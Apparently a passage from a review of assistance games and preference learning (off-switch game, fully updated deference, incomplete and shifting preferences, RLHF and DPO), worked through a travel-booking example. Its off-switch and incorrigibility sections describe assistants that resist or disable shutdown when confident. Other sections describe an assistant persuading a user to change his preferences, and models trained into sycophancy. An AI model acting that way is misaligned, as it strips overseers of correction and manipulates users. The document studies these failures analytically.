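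The optimal pair of policies depends on both players having agreed on it in advance. Suppose the user can open the timetable without losing any utility, and she uses this as a signal. If patient users open it and hurried users don't, and the assistant knows this, everyone gets the right ticket and the average utility is 0.80. The opposite code works equally well. But if the user follows one code and the assistant follows the other, patient users get the flight and hurried users get the train. The average utility then falls to 0.55, below the 0.70 from booking the flight for everybody. A dissertation on assistance games, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, reports the same danger in a repeated choice problem, where purely communicative strategies can achieve optimal learning but perform arbitrarily badly if the two codes differ.

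Taking every action at face value has risks too. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot who take turns adding blocks to a structure. After two blocks, shape A needs one at the side next, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. A robot that assumes the person is a perfect expert who ignores it will treat a side block as only weak evidence for A. The block raises the robot's probability for A from b to 2b/(1 + b). If b is 0.3, the new probability is 0.46, so the robot puts a block on top and completes B. If the person had put her block on top instead, the robot would have added one at the side and also completed B, so she cannot get shape A with either move.

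A robot that expects the user to teach it interprets her actions differently. A user who wants B does better to put her block on top, which leaves no doubt, so the robot infers that a block at the side means A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that for a class of games in which one action can reveal the goal, this one extra round of reasoning about each other gives an optimal solution to the whole game. Earlier critics worried that such robots depend too heavily on the user actually teaching. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that the robot at least responds more to what she does, so she has more control over the result. That helps a user who can find out how the robot interprets her actions, but it is little help to one who gets only one try.

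### The value of a veto

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the same kind of game to study whether an assistant would let its user switch it off. The assistant can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the user either allows the action or switches the assistant off. The action gives the user utility U, which only she knows, and switching the assistant off gives her 0.

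Acting at once is worth E[U], and switching off is worth 0. A rational user allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so proposing is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The gain over the better of the other two choices is

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is never negative. It is positive whenever the assistant thinks that U could have either sign.

In the travel example, the assistant proposes the flight, and if the user vetoes it, she takes the train. U is the flight's utility minus the train's, which is 0.3 for a hurried user and −0.2 for a patient one. If the two types of user are equally likely, booking the flight at once is worth 0.05 more than the train on average, and proposing it is worth 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 more. The veto therefore adds 0.10, the same as a truthful answer to the lottery question. The veto and the answer both spare the patient user a loss of 0.2 and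 change nothing for the hurried user.

This depends on the connection between the veto and what she wants. If the switch went off at random, as in a lightning strike, waiting would be worth something between acting and stopping, and could never beat both. It also depends on the assistant's uncertainty and on the user's reliability:

| Assistant's belief | User's errors | Expected gain from a veto |
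|---|---|---|
| Patient or hurried, even odds | None | 0.10 |
| Patient or hurried, even odds | 1 in 10 | 0.075 |
| Hurried with probability 0.9 | None | 0.02 |
| Hurried with probability 0.9 | 1 in 10 | −0.009 |
| Certain that the train is worth 0.4 | None | 0 |
| Certain that the train is worth 0.4 | 1 in 10 | −0.03 |

The gain can be negative because the assistant must obey a veto, whereas it could ignore an unreliable answer. If the assistant is certain of 0.4 and the user is in fact patient, a reliable veto would leave her 0.2 better off, but the assistant expects to gain nothing from it. Once it also allows for mistakes, it prefers to book without asking.

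Sometimes that preference is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. For a normally distributed belief about U, with mean μ and variance σ², they derive

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the user allows the action, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that she overrules the assistant's best guess. The first term is large if the assistant is very uncertain and her decisions respond strongly to U. The second term is what the assistant would expect to lose if she overruled it at random.

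Making the assistant less certain than the evidence warrants could strengthen its incentive to wait, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that it also makes the assistant less useful. The loss grows with the number of actions the assistant can choose from. The assistant was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

Later work relaxed the assumptions about the user. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any belief and any pattern of irrationality and shows that the assistant's choice depends on only five statistics. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, considered several kinds of bounded rationality and again found that the assistant leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about the user's utility.

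In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), by Garber and colleagues, each side can know things about the world that the other doesn't. Suppose the assistant has learned that today's flight will arrive early with probability 0.95, while the user still puts the probability at 0.7 and the assistant can't tell her what it has learned. A patient user would veto the flight and lose 0.05. Booking it without asking is now better for her, even though both want the same thing. According to Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Garber and colleagues also show that giving the user more information can make the assistant less willing to wait.

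### A wrong prior and an assistant that has finished learning

Uncertainty helps only if it covers the right possibilities. Suppose the designer assumes that a slow arrival is worth either 0.4 or 0.6. The flight is better in both cases, so the assistant treats any veto as a mistake. A patient user, for whom a slow arrival is worth 0.9, cannot convince it otherwise. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructed scenarios in which programmers' errors in the reward function similarly remove the incentive to obey a shutdown command. He argued for systems whose obedience requires less to be correct, such as one small, verified module rather than the whole prior.

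Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a dispute between the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, and Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. The article illustrates the problem using the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is unsure about the colour, but not about whether anyone wants the paperclips.

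MIRI objects that an assistant has little reason to defer once it has learned all it can. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* explains that an assistant unsure of its goal may do better to learn the goal by observing people than to let them shut it down. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already called this an important limitation. In their game the user's decision is the only source of information, and an assistant with other sources might disable the off switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

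Suppose the hurried traveller has taken two trains because he wrongly believed that flights were usually late. The assistant now gives a probability of 0.997 to his being patient. If he then learns how often flights are really late and wants to refuse the next train, his veto would be worth 0.3, but the assistant expects it to be worth 0.003 × 0.3 = 0.0009. If the assistant also thinks that one veto decision in ten is a mistake, the expected gain from letting him veto the train is −0.019, so it would rather book without asking.

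Defenders of the approach reply that an assistant which has learned the user's utility correctly no longer needs her veto. They add that a user's behaviour often fits several utility functions, so a careful assistant will remain uncertain. Both points are sound, but neither covers the misinformed traveller, who most needs a veto because his assistant learned from a wrong model of his behaviour. Uncertainty also doesn't protect a user if all the utility functions the assistant still considers possible favour the same action. The off-switch result is therefore a good reason to build uncertainty into an assistant, but that uncertainty can't replace a safeguard against errors in the learning method.

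*Human Control* (2023) lists four conditions that together guarantee that a CIRL assistant shuts down when it should:

- It can work out the hidden variable in the model from its observations.
- It is able to control the shutdown.
- The user doesn't request a shutdown when none is needed.
- It knows what the user has observed.

Nayebi instead gives the assistant five separate objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to the user, keeping the switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing the task. In a single round, the assistant always waits for approval, whatever it believes about the user's utility. It would propose the flight even when nine in ten users are hurried and one veto decision in ten is wrong, though this loses 0.009 on average. Nayebi also proves that obedience and benefit are logically independent. An assistant that always accepts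 correction can still leave the user worse off, so benefit is guaranteed only if the user reliably stops harmful actions.

### Building houses with an assistant

For years researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, usually with around ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used a version of the video game Minecraft in which an assistant helps a person build a house without seeing the plan. The game has a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, ten block types, more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals and over 20,000 possible actions. Each correct change to a block earns both players one point, and each incorrect change loses them one.

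An assistant trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to build almost nothing because most early guesses about the house were wrong and lost points. AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go, with a neural network that also predicts the block at each location and the user's next move. It then searches through possible sequences of actions, using those predictions in place of the facts it can't see.

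The assistant also needs a model of the user. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 building sessions and compared the players' behaviour with eight models. Models that maximised reward, with or without noise, predicted people poorly and produced the worst assistants. The best models combined imitation of the recorded players with planning. These results are a reason for caution about the noisy-rationality formula, which much of the earlier work relied on.

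The team tested the assistants on unseen houses with two simulated users, one based on imitation alone and one that also planned:

| Simulated user | Assistant | House completed | User's building actions | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Imitation | Best PPO version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Imitation | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| Imitation and planning | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
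| Imitation and planning | Pretrained to predict the user's actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation and planning | Fine-tuned on an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Imitation and planning | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then each built a house under four conditions, in random order after a practice round: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. They rated the fine-tuned assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05). When a participant broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the other misplaced ones.

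The comparison with fine-tuning is less decisive than it appears from the ratings, because the fine-tuned assistant had only nine sessions with an expert helper to imitate. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual next step in training current assistants, because it is hard to judge single moves in Minecraft. They also trained the assistant with a fixed model of the user, so it learned to respond well to people, but the training didn't account for a user who adapts her teaching to the assistant.

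### Proven limits

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) let both players learn over many rounds. In each round, the user sees her current preference and acts, and the assistant responds to her action. If the user has ten possible preferences and each player has ten possible actions, there are 10²⁰ possible pairs of policies, too many to check one by one.

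Each of the user's actions, together with the assistant's response to it, is an option she can choose. Adding an option helps less when she already has good ones, and efficient methods exist for problems with this property. The resulting algorithms guarantee about 63% (1 − 1/e) of the reward of the best fixed pair of policies, minus a shortfall that grows more slowly than the number of rounds T. The shortfall grows roughly as T^(3/4), or as √T if the players share a code from the start.

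No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless fast randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP, which few computer scientists expect. The limit holds even if one planner chooses both policies, so better communication would not remove it. The guarantee also requires that the user's preferences don't change in response to the assistant, for example because of what it books.

These are worst-case results, and tasks with more structure can be easier. AssistanceZero handled 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals because houses follow patterns and it could predict each house one block at a time.

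*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) studies how many messages rational agents must exchange to agree approximately, with high probability, on a set of tasks. They can always reach such agreement, but for agents with limited computing power the work required can grow exponentially with the size of the task space, the number of tasks and the number of agents. Nayebi takes such barriers as a reason to give an assistant a small set of values instead of trying to convey everything the user wants.

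## What the models assume about a user's preferences

The models assume that the user has a complete utility function, that it stays fixed while the assistant works, that her answers and actions reveal it, and that the assistant's job is to satisfy it. They make these assumptions whether the assistant learns by interviewing the user, observing her behaviour or playing a shared game with her. Critics dispute all four assumptions, and the early researchers had some doubts too.

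### Options that a user cannot compare

All the models assume completeness, von Neumann and Morgenstern's condition that, for any two options, the user either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An assistant may not know the user's utility function, but every function it considers ranks all the options.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people sometimes have "preferential gaps", pairs of options where they have no preference but don't value the two equally. In their example, a person can stay in a democratic country, at severe risk of poverty, or move to a materially secure country without political freedom.

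A user who has no preference between two options may value them equally, or she may have a gap in her preferences, meaning she neither ranks one above the other nor values them equally. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) uses the small improvement test to distinguish the two cases. Suppose a traveller has no preference between the train and a flight that arrives early with probability 0.7, and the airline then raises the probability to 0.75. If she had valued the two options equally, she would now prefer the flight, so if she still has no preference, she has a gap. The gap may cover every probability from 0.6 to 0.8. To the assistant, this range looks like its own uncertainty after a few yes-or-no questions, but further questions won't narrow it.

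Such gaps may arise because the options serve different values. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that liberty, equality, mercy and other values have no common measure. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that, if he is right, no consistent utility function can represent them completely. Any attempt must weight the values arbitrarily, violate transitivity by switching between orderings, or leave some values out. The traveller might rate a slow arrival 0.9 for comfort and 0.4 for time. If she finds any weight on comfort from 0.4 to 0.8 reasonable, with the rest on time, the arrival's overall value could be anything from 0.6 to 0.8.

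One argument for completeness is that a trader could exploit someone whose preferences are incomplete. Suppose she holds a train ticket that includes lunch. She has no preference between it and a flight, so she accepts a swap. She also has no preference between the flight and a train ticket without lunch, so she swaps again and ends up with a worse ticket than she started with. But she can prevent this by refusing any option that is worse than one she has already given up. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that rationality doesn't require completeness, a view that many decision theorists share.

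Most preference data come from forced choices, in which the user can't answer that two options are incomparable. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, model a user who settles each forced choice by weighting her two criteria slightly differently every time. If option x beats option y by Δ₁ on one criterion and Δ₂ on the other, she picks x with a probability of about

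Φ( (tΔ₁ + (1 − t)Δ₂) / (τ |Δ₁ − Δ₂|) )

where t is her usual weight on the first criterion, τ is the standard deviation of that weight, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the traveller usually gives comfort a weight of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The train beats the flight by 0.2 on comfort and loses by 0.3 on time, so she takes the train with probability Φ(−0.05/0.05), or about 0.16. To an assistant that assumes completeness, she appears to value a slow arrival at 0.65 and to book the wrong ticket one time in six. In fact she has made no mistakes.

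This misreading weakens the assistant's reason to accept a veto, because an assistant that is certain of the user's utility won't defer to a user who seems error-prone. In 1,000 simulations by Benavoli and colleagues, an assistant that learned only a single best estimate from 30 noisy preferences never deferred, while assistants that tracked their uncertainty, even roughly, did.

The proposed fix lets the user say that two options are incomparable. The assistant keeps a separate utility for each criterion and ranks one option above another only if it dominates the other. If the user is rational, no other action dominates deferring to her. However, several utilities are harder to estimate than one, so the assistant is likely to be less certain and to consult her more often.

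Wang suggests an ensemble of reward models with different weights. If the models rank two options the same way, the assistant has a preference, and if their rankings differ, it treats the choice as hard. For example, two models that give comfort weights of 0.4 and 0.8 value a train at 0.6 and 0.8. Their rankings differ when the train is compared with a flight worth 0.7 or 0.75, as the small improvement test requires, but both rank a flight worth 0.85 above the train. Wang did not test the design. It uses the same calculation as the older rule that discards an option only if every candidate utility function rejects it. Under that rule, the functions differed because the assistant didn't know the user's preferences, so it could settle the matter by asking, but a user with a gap in their preferences would have no answer to give.

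Wang also doubts that most people could use an "incomparable" answer reliably, because they would have to distinguish it from indifference and from uncertainty. A minority of philosophers think that a user facing a hard choice has a complete ranking but doesn't know it. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) argues that violations of the rationality axioms are often oversights, and that an assistant that imitates them fails to support the person's actual interests. This is convincing for cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, which most people would want to correct, but less convincing for a gap in their ranking that remains after careful thought.

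For many assistants, it is a small problem to assume that users can weigh one value against another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list travel planning and buying groceries among the narrow tasks in which people often know how to do this. Prenatal testing is harder for the early models because a woman may have no exchange rate between a miscarriage and the birth of an affected child, yet the interview about her preferences required her to state one.

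### Preferences that change

Boutilier's 2002 model explicitly assumes that the user's preferences don't change, and the hidden-goal model and assistance games also hold the user's goal or reward parameters fixed. INCA is an exception because it adjusts its weights after each new choice the user makes, so it could follow a gradual change in taste.

Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot's theory of adaptive utility, from the 1970s, already offered an alternative in which people learn their own utilities through experience. Suppose a flight is worth 0.7 to a traveller who is new to long train journeys, and she thinks a slow arrival by train is equally likely to be worth 0.9 or 0.4. For a single trip, she prefers the flight, because the train is worth only 0.65 on average. If she is making two trips, she does better to try the train first. She then knows which ticket suits her, so the second trip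 is worth 0.80 on average. The total is 1.45, compared with 1.40 for two flights.

An assistant that expects a settled utility function will misunderstand a user who is still learning her own tastes. If it asks before the first trip whether she prefers a slow arrival to the lottery at 0.7, she truthfully says no. The program of Chajewska and colleagues would then rule out every value above 0.7. If she tries the train and loves it, her next truthful answer will contradict the first, and no candidate utility function will fit both. The assistant needs to model both her tastes and her current beliefs about them.

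Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution. If preferences change only because people learn, the assistant can still aim at the preferences they would have with more information. But preferences also drift, and people sometimes change them deliberately, for instance by practising an art form to appreciate it. The later preferences aren't necessarily better informed. Tzeng and Dignum (2025) add in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* that some apparent changes are temporary. An employee who values honesty may withhold information from a client during a negotiation because her manager tells her to. An assistant would be wrong to treat this as a new preference.

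It is easy to add gradual change to a POMDP by letting the hidden state change over time. Suppose a patient user has a 5% chance of becoming hurried with each trip, and a hurried user has the same chance of becoming patient. An assistant that is 99% sure the user is patient will be only 67% sure after ten trips without new evidence. It still books the train, but the value of asking her again has risen from 0.003 to about 0.10.

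The difficulty grows when the assistant's own actions change the user's preferences. Suppose an assistant will book ten trips for a hurried user. It can book ten flights, each worth 0.7 to him, or it can book trains and send him articles about the pleasures of slow travel. He finds the first two train journeys unpleasant, and they are worth 0.4 each, but he then comes to value a slow arrival, and the remaining eight are worth 0.9 each.

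| Assistant's plan | Scored by his utility at the time | Scored by his original utility |
|---|---|---|
| Ten flights | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Trains and persuasion | 8.0 | 4.0 |

An assistant that adds up a user's satisfaction at the time of each trip will persuade him to be more patient if there are more than five trips, because a patient user is easier to satisfy. This comparison assumes that his utilities before and after the change share a common scale, but adding them up already requires that assumption.

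Scoring by his original utility removes the incentive but creates another problem. If he had come to enjoy trains through a friend, the assistant would keep booking flights, each worth 0.2 less to him than the train. His later approval can't settle the matter either, because the persuasion produced it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that satisfying expressed preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that shapes what they want. A designer would have to decide which kinds of influence are legitimate, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that there is no obvious way to do so.

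Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the assistant should have incomplete preferences. It would rank plans that involve the same sequence of contexts but have no preference between plans that involve different sequences. In the traveller's case, the assistant would rank bookings for a user who stays hurried, and rank bookings for one who becomes patient after two trips, but it would not prefer one of these futures to the other. It would then have no incentive to persuade him or to avoid persuading him, so he could still change as a side effect of its bookings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it remains unclear how to build such preferences into systems at scale.

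### Answers that depend on the question

The interview models assume that a user's utility exists before the interview, and they treat her replies as evidence of it. Chajewska and colleagues recognized that this assumption was doubtful, noting that the final value depends on both the method and the order in which an interviewer tries values of p. In titration, p falls in small steps until the user changes her answer. In "ping-pong", p alternates between high and low values.

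Health researchers have measured the effect of the order. They often use the time trade-off, in which people say how many years in full health are as good as a longer period with some condition. *Time trade-off*, an article on the variants of this method, reports that titration gives values 0.10 to 0.15 higher than ping-pong. This result comes from a randomised trial in which healthy volunteers used one of two computer programs that were identical except for the search procedure. Each volunteer used only one program, so the trial shows a shift in averages but not how much any individual's answers would move.

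A shift of 0.10 could change a booking. If a traveller's value is 0.65 under ping-pong and 0.75 under titration, she gets a flight after one interview and a train after the other. Repeating the titration doesn't help, because averaging removes random errors but not a constant shift. A shift of up to 0.15 matters only for users whose value is between 0.55 and 0.85. The patient and hurried users are further than that from 0.7, so their bookings wouldn't change.

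Titration also gives people a reason to answer carelessly, because some answers end the questions sooner. A higher starting value tends to raise the final value, too.

The strongest evidence about individuals comes from *An exploration of methods for obtaining 0 = dead anchors*, in which about 300 respondents judged the same severe health state in three ways. They used a time trade-off, a visual rating scale and a task that located death among the health states. The table shows how many rated the state as better than being dead:

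| | Imagining a child | Imagining an adult |
|---|---|---|
| Time trade-off | 41.8% | 22.7% |
| Rating scale | 70.2% | 36.8% |
| Locating death | 32.8% | 23.1% |
| Same verdict by all three methods | 36.5% | 53.2% |

If the three verdicts had been unrelated, about 21% of respondents would have given consistent answers about the child by chance, and about 40% about the adult. The actual answers were only slightly more consistent than this. The verdicts determine which outcome is worse, not just how much worse it is, so an assistant that sets its scale by each user's worst outcome could get a different scale from each method.

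Other studies consistently find lower values with rating scales than with the standard gamble. *Evaluation of Preference and Utility Measures for Transoral Thyroidectomy*, which concerns two kinds of thyroid surgery, found this in every scenario. The researchers suggest this is because people dislike risk and overestimate small probabilities. In expected-utility theory, a dislike of risk is part of the utility function, so only the second explanation describes an error. *Dermatology patient-derived health utility of facial angiofibroma associated with tuberous sclerosis complex* also found lower values with the rating scale than with the standard gamble or the time trade-off. The standard gamble and the time trade-off didn't differ overall, but they did for blindness in both eyes (p = 0.003).

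Elicitation methods can agree under favourable conditions. In *Similar responses to EQ-5D-3L by two elicitation methods*, 313 medical students valued 18 hypothetical health states with a rating scale and a time trade-off, 72 hours apart. The two methods gave similar results, but the students were a deliberately homogeneous group, and the researchers rescaled the answers to a common range before comparing value sets for the whole group. Agreement between group averages doesn't show that each student gave consistent answers.

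The discrepancies could mean that the user has a definite utility that each method distorts, in which case the assistant can estimate the distortion and subtract it. Or they could mean that she constructs a preference when someone asks, so there is no earlier number to recover. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take the second view. They describe a person who first evaluates the options by separate concepts, such as comfort or honesty, then weighs those evaluations against each other where she can, and finally decides. On this account, a question about a missed meeting could lead the user to give time more weight than a question about the journey would.

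Behaviour has the same ambiguity. Wang gives the example of someone who chooses Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday. He may have preferred Lisbon all along, picked it arbitrarily, or found the choice hard and formed a preference by thinking it over. The booking alone doesn't show which.

A practical fix is to ask the same question in several ways and act only when the answers lead to the same choice. If titration gives 0.85 and ping-pong gives 0.75, the assistant can book the train without deciding which figure is right. If one answer is above 0.7 and the other is below it, the assistant can show the user the conflict. This approach doesn't assume that the user has one true utility, but it makes interviews longer, which was already a problem in the prenatal work.

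### What an assistant should satisfy

Even if the interview works perfectly and the assistant knows the user's preferences, it may be wrong to satisfy them. In *Value Alignment*, a Stanford lecture, Hu (2026) distinguishes between what a person intends, what she prefers and what is in her best interest. What she literally says can differ from all three.

A traveller with an ear infection types "book the first flight on Tuesday". He means the 8 a.m. flight he usually takes and doesn't know the airline has added one at 5 a.m. If he saw the whole timetable, he would choose a flight on Monday evening so he could go out with friends. His doctor has told him that flying could damage his hearing, but he understands the risk and would still rather fly.

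| What the assistant follows | Booking |
|---|---|
| His words | Tuesday, 5 a.m. flight |
| His intention | Tuesday, 8 a.m. flight |
| His preference | Monday evening flight |
| His benefit | Train |

The early models would book the Monday flight, because a utility function represents the user's preferences over all the options. Their formulas would also work with a measure of his welfare, but a standard gamble couldn't provide that measure, because his answers would reflect his preference for flying.

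If the user didn't know about the risk, the assistant could follow the preferences he would have with full information, which might favour the train. But in this example he already knows about the risk, so that approach doesn't help. If the assistant booked the train anyway, it would be replacing his judgement about his health with its own, which is a strong reason to keep preferences as the target even when they are unwise. The assistant could also be wrong about what is good for him.

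The targets are often confused in practice. According to a research brief from IEAI (2026), an institute at the Technical University of Munich, most AI systems deployed at scale are built on the assumption that behaviour that fits people's preferences also fits their values. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) finds the same confusion in the common aim of making AI "helpful, honest, and harmless". Helpfulness seems to concern utility and harmlessness norms, while honesty falls between the two.

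Most of the early models leave out people other than the user, who matter as well. Hu imagines many users with AI agents that buy concert tickets at the best price. Each agent may serve its own user faithfully, but together they can cause price spikes and give some buyers an unfair advantage.

*Position* (2026), a workshop paper, argues that even coherent and locally legitimate preferences often lead societies into dysfunction. It proposes that AI systems should aim to be competent within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and adapt to people's values only within those limits.

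An ordinary utility function can't easily express a fixed limit. Suppose an assistant must stop when the user tells it to, and each further booking would add up to 0.2 to her utility. A bonus of 1 for obeying outweighs four bookings but may not outweigh six. No finite bonus is large enough for every number of bookings, and an infinite one would give all obedient plans the same utility, so the assistant couldn't choose between them. Benavoli and colleagues, like Nayebi, instead use a strict order of priority, in which the assistant compares plans by utility only if they are equally obedient. This violates continuity, another of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, because no amount of the lower good can compensate for any loss of the higher one.

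Strict priority works well for clear commands, such as an order to shut down, but badly for a rule like "do not kill". Every car journey carries some risk of a fatal accident, so an assistant that gave this rule strict priority might refuse to drive anywhere.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want to replace preferences as the target with standards for a system's social role that the people affected should agree on. For a personal assistant, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant. In the example, a good assistant would probably point out the Monday flight, mention the danger to the traveller's hearing and then book whatever he chose. This is sensible advice, and the assistant can give it without assigning a number to the value of his hearing.

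Wang objects that role-specific norms can themselves lead to options that nobody can rank. If the traveller has asked the assistant not to discuss his health, being frank about it conflicts with respecting his wishes. Wang also expects preferences to remain important in alignment, because data about behaviour are plentiful and the alternatives are less democratic, since they rely more on experts.

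## What preference learning in current AI systems keeps and drops

Data about people's preferences are plentiful, and developers use them to train language models, the text-generating systems behind current AI assistants. This training shares much of its mathematics with the early models, but it usually fits one reward function to the judgements of many people, long before any particular user asks for anything.

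### From comparisons to a trained model

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide the standard procedure, RLHF for short, into three stages:

1. The developer trains a language model to imitate good answers that people have written.
2. Labellers compare answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer uses their choices to fit a reward model r(x, y), which scores answer y to prompt x.
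3. A reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores.

People find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. In one recorded comparison, a person asked who the South African president was. One system answered Jacob Zuma, while another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer.

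The second stage relies on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). This is the noisy-rationality formula for two options, with the reliability β absorbed into the reward. At β = 10, a patient labeller's preference for the train over the flight is worth 10 × 0.2 = 2 units of reward. Adding the same amount to every score changes nothing, so comparisons can reveal only differences in reward.

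The developer chooses the reward model that makes the recorded choices most probable, by maximising

Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where y_w is the answer the labeller chose and y_l the one she rejected. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, this is logistic regression on the differences between features, and it learns from the same kind of data as INCA did. In practice, developers often take a pretrained language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train the whole network.

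The third stage maximises expected reward minus a penalty:

E[r(x, y)] − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π gives the language model's probabilities for its answers, and π_ref gives those of a reference model, usually the one from the first stage. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart they are. Without the penalty, the language model may learn to exploit errors in the reward model. The best solution has a simple form:

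π\*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/τ)

This can be turned round to express the reward through the language model's own probabilities. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, puts that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(τ [log π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)])

The developer can then train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Lambert's (2025) textbook, also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats both RLHF and these direct methods as "preference fine-tuning".

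Before the approach was applied to text, Christiano and colleagues (2017) fitted rewards to people's choices between short segments of behaviour, a method that *RENEW* (2026) summarises. Today the labeller may well be another language model. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines the training of two model families, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, which both went through imitation, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify. For the DPO stage of OLMo 3, a heuristic supplied 125,000 pairs, a GPT model judged another 125,000, and 10,000 came from synthetic conversations. Few, if any, of these comparisons recorded a person's choice. After DPO, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model was more than twice as likely to agree sycophantically with users, and the tendency persisted through the last stage.

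According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), developers often skip preference tuning for reasoning and agent work whose results a program can check. If the program checks only whether the assistant bought a valid ticket to the right city, the train and the flight earn the same reward. The user's utility function then doesn't affect this stage of training, and the problem of omitted attributes returns.

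### Comparison with the early models

| | Early models | Standard preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Whose utility | One user's | One function for all labellers |
| Prior | Distribution over users, or a set of possible utilities | None over users |
| Evidence | The user's answers, choices and actions | Labellers' comparisons of finished outputs |
| Estimate | Usually a distribution or a set | One score per output |
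| When to ask | When the answer is worth more than the burden | Labellers answer before the system is in use |
| When to defer | When the expected gain from a veto is positive | No separate calculation |

The right-hand column describes the basic method, and later work fills several gaps. Current systems keep the early models' use of a single number to represent preference, their assumption that choices are noisily rational, and their aim of maximising an expected value.

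Planning is often missing too. Liu and colleagues explain that many RLHF methods treat each prompt as a separate problem. Such training does not reward a question whose benefit comes only after the user replies, unless labellers like the question itself.

A language model learns about its current user from what she writes. Riedl and Desai argue that training on instructions makes it better at inferring what she leaves out of a request. If she mentions that she hates rushing to airports, it may well suggest the train. But standard training doesn't require it to calculate the probability that she is patient, or how much asking her a question would improve the booking.

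Developers can choose their comparisons as carefully as Chajewska and colleagues' program chose its questions. If the reward model predicts that one answer will win with probability q, the information from a comparison is proportional to q(1 − q). This factor is 0.25 when q is 0.5 and about 0.05 when q is 0.95, so comparisons with q near 0.5 are more informative, other things being equal. These comparisons improve the reward model for everyone, whereas the earlier program asked about the outcomes that mattered to one woman's decision.

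### What pooled comparisons recover

Suppose 55% of labellers value a slow arrival at 0.9 and 45% at 0.4, and each always picks the ticket she would prefer for herself. They then choose the train in 55% of comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a reward ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20 higher than the flight's.

| | Train | Flight |
|---|---|---|
| Share of comparisons won | 55% | 45% |
| Average utility | 0.675 | 0.700 |
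| Who gets the wrong ticket | 45%, who lose 0.3 each | 55%, who lose 0.2 each |
| Average loss | 0.135 | 0.110 |

The reward model scores the train higher although the flight has the higher average utility, and neither ticket suits everyone. The third stage can widen the majority's lead. If the reference model recommends each ticket half the time, the trained model recommends the train 55% of the time at τ = 1, 88% at τ = 0.1, and almost always as τ approaches zero. These rates are the same for hurried and patient users unless the prompt shows which kind of user is asking.

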